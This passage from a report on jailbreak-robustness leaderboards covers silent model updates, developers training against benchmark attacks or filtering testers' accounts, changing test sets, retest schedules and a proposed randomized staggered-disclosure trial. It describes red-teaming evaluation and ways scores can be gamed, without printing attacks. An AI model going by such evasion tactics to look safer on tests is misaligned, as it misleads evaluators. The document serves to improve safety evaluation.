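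The usual sign that a developer has updated a model without renaming it is a change in the model's score. F5 Labs' *The small model cliff* (2026) compared monthly scores from February to May. The original GPT-5 varied by 29.9 points and a preview of Gemini 3 Pro by 55.7, while six Claude releases with a fixed date in their names each stayed within 2.5 points. F5 Labs attributes part of the volatility to updates shipped under an unchanged name. That is plausible, but the comparison gives it only limited support, because some scores had little room to move. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for instance, never scored below 96 out of 100.

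Dating each result lets readers see how old it is. Gray Swan puts a measurement date on every chart. Artificial Analysis leaves the launch scores in its original article and updates a separate live page.

A publisher can also detect unannounced changes to a model by sending it the same 200 attack prompts every week, which costs $4 a week at 2 cents per request. If the share of prompts that succeed rises from 20% to 30%, the difference is about 2.3 times its standard error, which is enough to justify a full retest. At the 5% significance level, an unchanged model would still trigger two or three false alarms a year, so the publisher shouldn't change a score based on an alarm alone.

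Developers that have fixed a flaw should be able to ask for a retest. The publisher should publish the result of every retest, not just the best one. If scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 5 points, the best of three retests will be about 4 points too high on average.

### When a developer trains against the test

A developer that trains its model on the attacks a ranking uses can raise the model's score without making it much safer. Maple and colleagues keep their attacks secret partly for this reason. They also warn that a developer may train a model to recognise the form of a jailbreak and refuse whatever question it contains.

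Harmless questions can expose this. Suppose a bakery's chatbot gives its opening hours to 98% of customers who ask plainly, but to only 40% of those who ask in the wording of a known jailbreak. The chatbot is reacting to the wording. Its refusals block that jailbreak, but a new wording may get through.

Another sign is a model scoring much higher on familiar test items than on fresh ones. MLCommons' general safety benchmark has more than 24,000 prompts in each language, split between a public practice set and a private official one. A model that does much better on the practice set has probably trained on it. Four of the five tests in the Artificial Analysis index are public, so developers could train on those too.

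Suppose a set of attacks succeeded 40% of the time at launch but 5% a year later, when a new set succeeds 30% of the time. The publisher should first run both sets on an unchanged open-weight model to check that they are equally difficult. If they are, only 10 of the 35 percentage points of improvement apply to attacks the developer hasn't seen.

FAR.AI can refresh its attacks easily because their components combine in more than 100 million ways. Two random samples of 1,000 would almost never share any combination, so FAR.AI could use a new sample to catch a developer that had blocked only the exact combinations in the July test. To catch one that had trained on the 67 components themselves, it would need new components. But FAR.AI partly wants developers to block those components, since Timm and colleagues designed their minimum standard around attacks that are already easy to obtain.

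A publisher can't keep test items fully private when the model is hosted, because every prompt passes through the developer's servers. The developer could keep the prompts, or recognise the tester's account and apply stricter filters to it. A publisher can reduce both risks by running some tests from ordinary customer accounts, where the terms allow it, and by reserving some items that it has never sent to anyone. It also needs a steady supply of new attacks. Gray Swan gets them from its public competitions, and has held 19 since September 2024, or about one every six weeks.

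### When the test itself changes

Adding new attacks to a test makes its scores harder to compare with earlier ones. F5's *Introducing the CASI Leaderboard* describes an attack library that gains more than 10,000 prompts a month. In July 2026 F5 Labs added another kind of attack to its tests. F5 Labs' *Adversarial Tales* (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.8's score had fallen about two points since June and Claude Haiku 4.5's about one, which could have happened without any change to either model.

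Scores moved much more between July and August:

| Model | July score | August score | Reduction in distance from 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.08 | 97.62 | 66% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 92.54 | 97.40 | 65% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81.13 | 93.18 | 64% |
| Grok 4.3 | 16.25 | 70.28 | 65% |

F5 probably changed its attacks, its judge or its formula, because all four models moved about 65% closer to a perfect score, including Qwen3.5-397B, whose released files can't change. Three companies are also very unlikely to have made the same proportional improvement in the same month. Grok 4.3's gain of 54 points is therefore weak evidence that FAR.AI's ranking, published on 29 July, led to a fix.

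The change wasn't a simple rescaling. A rescaling would have given even a model that scored zero in July about 65 in August, but F5 gave Grok 4.5 only 45.20. Readers therefore can't confidently convert other July scores to the August scale.

In a product article, F5 (2026) tells customers that a model scoring about 93 can score 73 to 77 a couple of months later "simply because the underlying model shifted", and recommends regular retesting, which F5 sells. Regular retesting is sensible, but a score can change even when the model doesn't, as Qwen3.5-397B's did when it rose by 12 points between July and August.

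To tell the two causes apart, a publisher can use every round of testing to rerun several models that it knows haven't changed. Open-weight models work well for this because the publisher can keep the files and run them at the same settings. At least one should have a middling or low score, since the strongest models' scores barely change. When the publisher replaces its attacks, it should run the old and new sets on every model in the same week and print both results. Statistical offices do much the same when they revise a price index.

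FAR.AI's judges also need checking, because all three run on a hosted OpenAI model that OpenAI could update or withdraw. Before each new edition, FAR.AI could have them score the same 600 hand-labelled replies again to see whether their error rates have changed.

MLCommons handles changes to its benchmark by releasing numbered versions. Version 1.1 will have wider attack coverage and better human labelling, so a model's grade could change between versions even if its safeguards don't. A change log serves the same purpose for a continuously updated ranking, provided it records changes to the attacks, judges and settings as well as new models.

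### How often the rankings retest

Publishers tend to promise that they will add new models, which is different from checking old entries again.

| Ranking | When it updates | Repeat tests of listed models |
|---|---|---|
| F5 Labs | Monthly | 43 of the 55 models in the July run had been tested before |
| 0DIN | Continuously | 40 scans of 26 models by 10 September, so at least 12 models had only one |
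| Gray Swan | With each new release | No interval given on the tracker's main page |
| FAR.AI | With each major release | No interval announced at launch |
| Artificial Analysis | Live page | No interval announced at launch |
| MLCommons | With each version | Tied to the next version |

Cisco also keeps a leaderboard, separate from its comparison of 15 models, and updates it on a rolling basis.

Retesting hosted models every quarter looks affordable. FAR.AI's average costs imply that its random search cost about $3,700 for Grok 4.5 and $5,000 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, not counting staff time. A reasonable schedule for hosted models would be the small weekly check and a full test every three months, with an "out of date" label on any model that misses a full test. Open-weight models need retesting only when the test changes.

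### Outcomes to measure

An accurate ranking might still do no good. No one appears to have published a study measuring how a jailbreak ranking affects fixes or misuse. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI hopes that transparency will turn security into "a race worth winning", but comparing models on a single date can't show whether that has happened.

A study would need at least the following outcomes:

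| Outcome | How to count it | Who has the data | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to fix | Days from private notice until held-back examples of the attack stop working | The publisher, if it retests often | Monthly tests can miss the true date by weeks |
| Return of the weakness | Share of fixed findings that work again on the developer's next model | The publisher | The new model may have a different name, price or purpose |
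| Misuse attempts | Attempts per million conversations, by model and domain | Developers, and companies that host open-weight models | A better filter detects more attempts |

Retesting old findings on the next model also catches weaknesses that nobody fixed. For example, Struppek and colleagues found that a public jailbreak still worked on DeepSeek's newer model.

Misuse is the hardest effect to count. After a repair, the developer's new filter may recognise attempts that the old one missed, so recorded misuse can rise even though the model has become safer. Developers can avoid this by running one version of the filter over stored conversations from the whole period. They would also all have to use the same counting method, because displacement can be detected only by comparing a fall in attempts on one company's model with a rise on another's. An AI safety institute could collect the totals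 without seeing individual conversations. No one can count misuse on copies of models that people run on their own computers.

### A trial with staggered listing

The experiment on companies' spam shows how to separate the effect of publicity from that of a private warning. A similar experiment on jailbreaks could work as follows.

The publisher reports every finding privately to the developer. After 14 days, it checks which findings still work and randomly assigns half of those to immediate public listing and the other half to listing on day 90. The public entry gives the model, domain and severity, but not the technique. The publisher retests each finding weekly until day 90 and compares how quickly developers fix the two groups. A finding that still works on day 90 stays in the analysis as "not fixed by day 90", because leaving it out would make slow developers look faster than they are.

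The same draw can also be used to measure harm. If misuse attempts rise more in the domains listed early, chance or a general trend is unlikely to explain the difference. Suppose early listing makes repairs 1.5 times as fast but raises the daily rate of successful misuse by 30% until the repair. By the formula at the start of the report, total harm from the time of listing would be about 1.3 / 1.5, or 87%, of what it would have been without early listing.

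Developers could distort the result by moving engineers from the unlisted findings to the listed ones, so that the listed findings get fixed sooner only because the others are delayed. The publisher can look for this by checking whether the developer's total number of fixes per month rises. Telling developers only that each finding will become public by day 90, and not which group it is in, reduces the temptation before the draw but not after it.

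The trial could also err in the opposite direction. Once a model has a bad public score, listing one more weakness may cause its developer little further embarrassment. The trial would measure the effect of that additional entry, so it would probably understate the effect of appearing on a ranking for the first time.

Choosing a finding's listing date at random is ethically defensible only when informed people could reasonably choose either date. The trial should therefore exclude jailbreaks that are already circulating, because buyers need the warning now, and those that give rare help with a mass-casualty weapon, because the publisher may have good reason to wait. It should also exclude open-weight models. Users left uninformed by a late listing never agreed to take part, so an independent committee should be able to override the draw and publish or withhold any finding if evidence of harm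 appears. Outsiders should make the draw and analyse the results, because the publisher has an interest in showing that its ranking works.

### How many findings a trial needs

The number of observed fixes determines how small an effect the trial can detect. If half the findings are in each group, the usual formula for comparing rates of fixing is

*F* = 4 × (1.960 + 0.842)² / (ln *h*)².

*F* is the number of fixes, and *h* is the early group's rate of fixing divided by the other group's. The value 1.960 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and 0.842 to an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. The formula gives 191 fixes when the early group's rate is 1.5 times the other group's (ln *h* = 0.405) and 66 when it is twice as high.

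The publisher would have to report about 313 findings to observe 191 fixes, because some findings will be fixed before the draw on day 14 and others will still be open on day 90. This estimate assumes that half of all findings would normally be fixed within 45 days and that early listing would raise the rate of fixing to 1.5 times normal. About 19% of findings would be fixed before the draw and left out of the comparison. Of the rest, 69% of the late group and 83% of the early group would be fixed by day 90.

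The draw has to assign individual findings to early or late listing, separately within each developer, so that a fast developer contributes equally to both groups. Assigning whole developers would not work with only six of them, because there are just 20 ways to choose the three that are listed early. Even if those three turned out to be the fastest, a result that extreme in either direction would occur by chance in 2 draws out of 20, so the trial could never reach the 5% significance level, however many findings it included.

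Findings from one developer still aren't independent, because one new filter may block ten jailbreaks on the same day. If five of those were listed early and five late, the filter would fix both halves together and hide any effect of publicity. The publisher should group jailbreaks that a single repair would probably block, and assign each group as a whole. The number of fixes then has to increase by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*, where *m* is the size of a group and *ρ* is the correlation between the times to fix within it. For groups of four with a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 2.5:

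| How much faster the early group's rate is | Fixes needed if all are independent | Fixes needed in groups of four |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times | 631 | 1,578 |
| 1.5 times | 191 | 478 |
| 2 times | 66 | 165 |
| 2.37 times, as Arora and colleagues estimated for software flaws | 43 | 108 |

The 697 successes in FAR.AI's July test, across its random and expert combinations, came from 67 components and affected only two models, so a few repairs might block most of them. No single publisher is likely to have enough separate findings for a trial soon. If several publishers pooled 25 findings a month in groups of four, they could detect a twofold effect after about 10 months and a 1.5-fold effect after about two and a half years, plus 90 days to follow up the last reports. The results would apply only to the few developers in the trial, and the publishers should report each developer's results separately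 in case publicity influences only some of them.

Until then, publishers could agree on a common record for each finding, with the dates of the private notice, the public listing and every retest. Outsiders could use these records to check whether developers improve more in ranked domains than in unranked ones. This comparison would be weaker evidence than a random draw would provide, because publishers tend to rank domains that developers already worry about.
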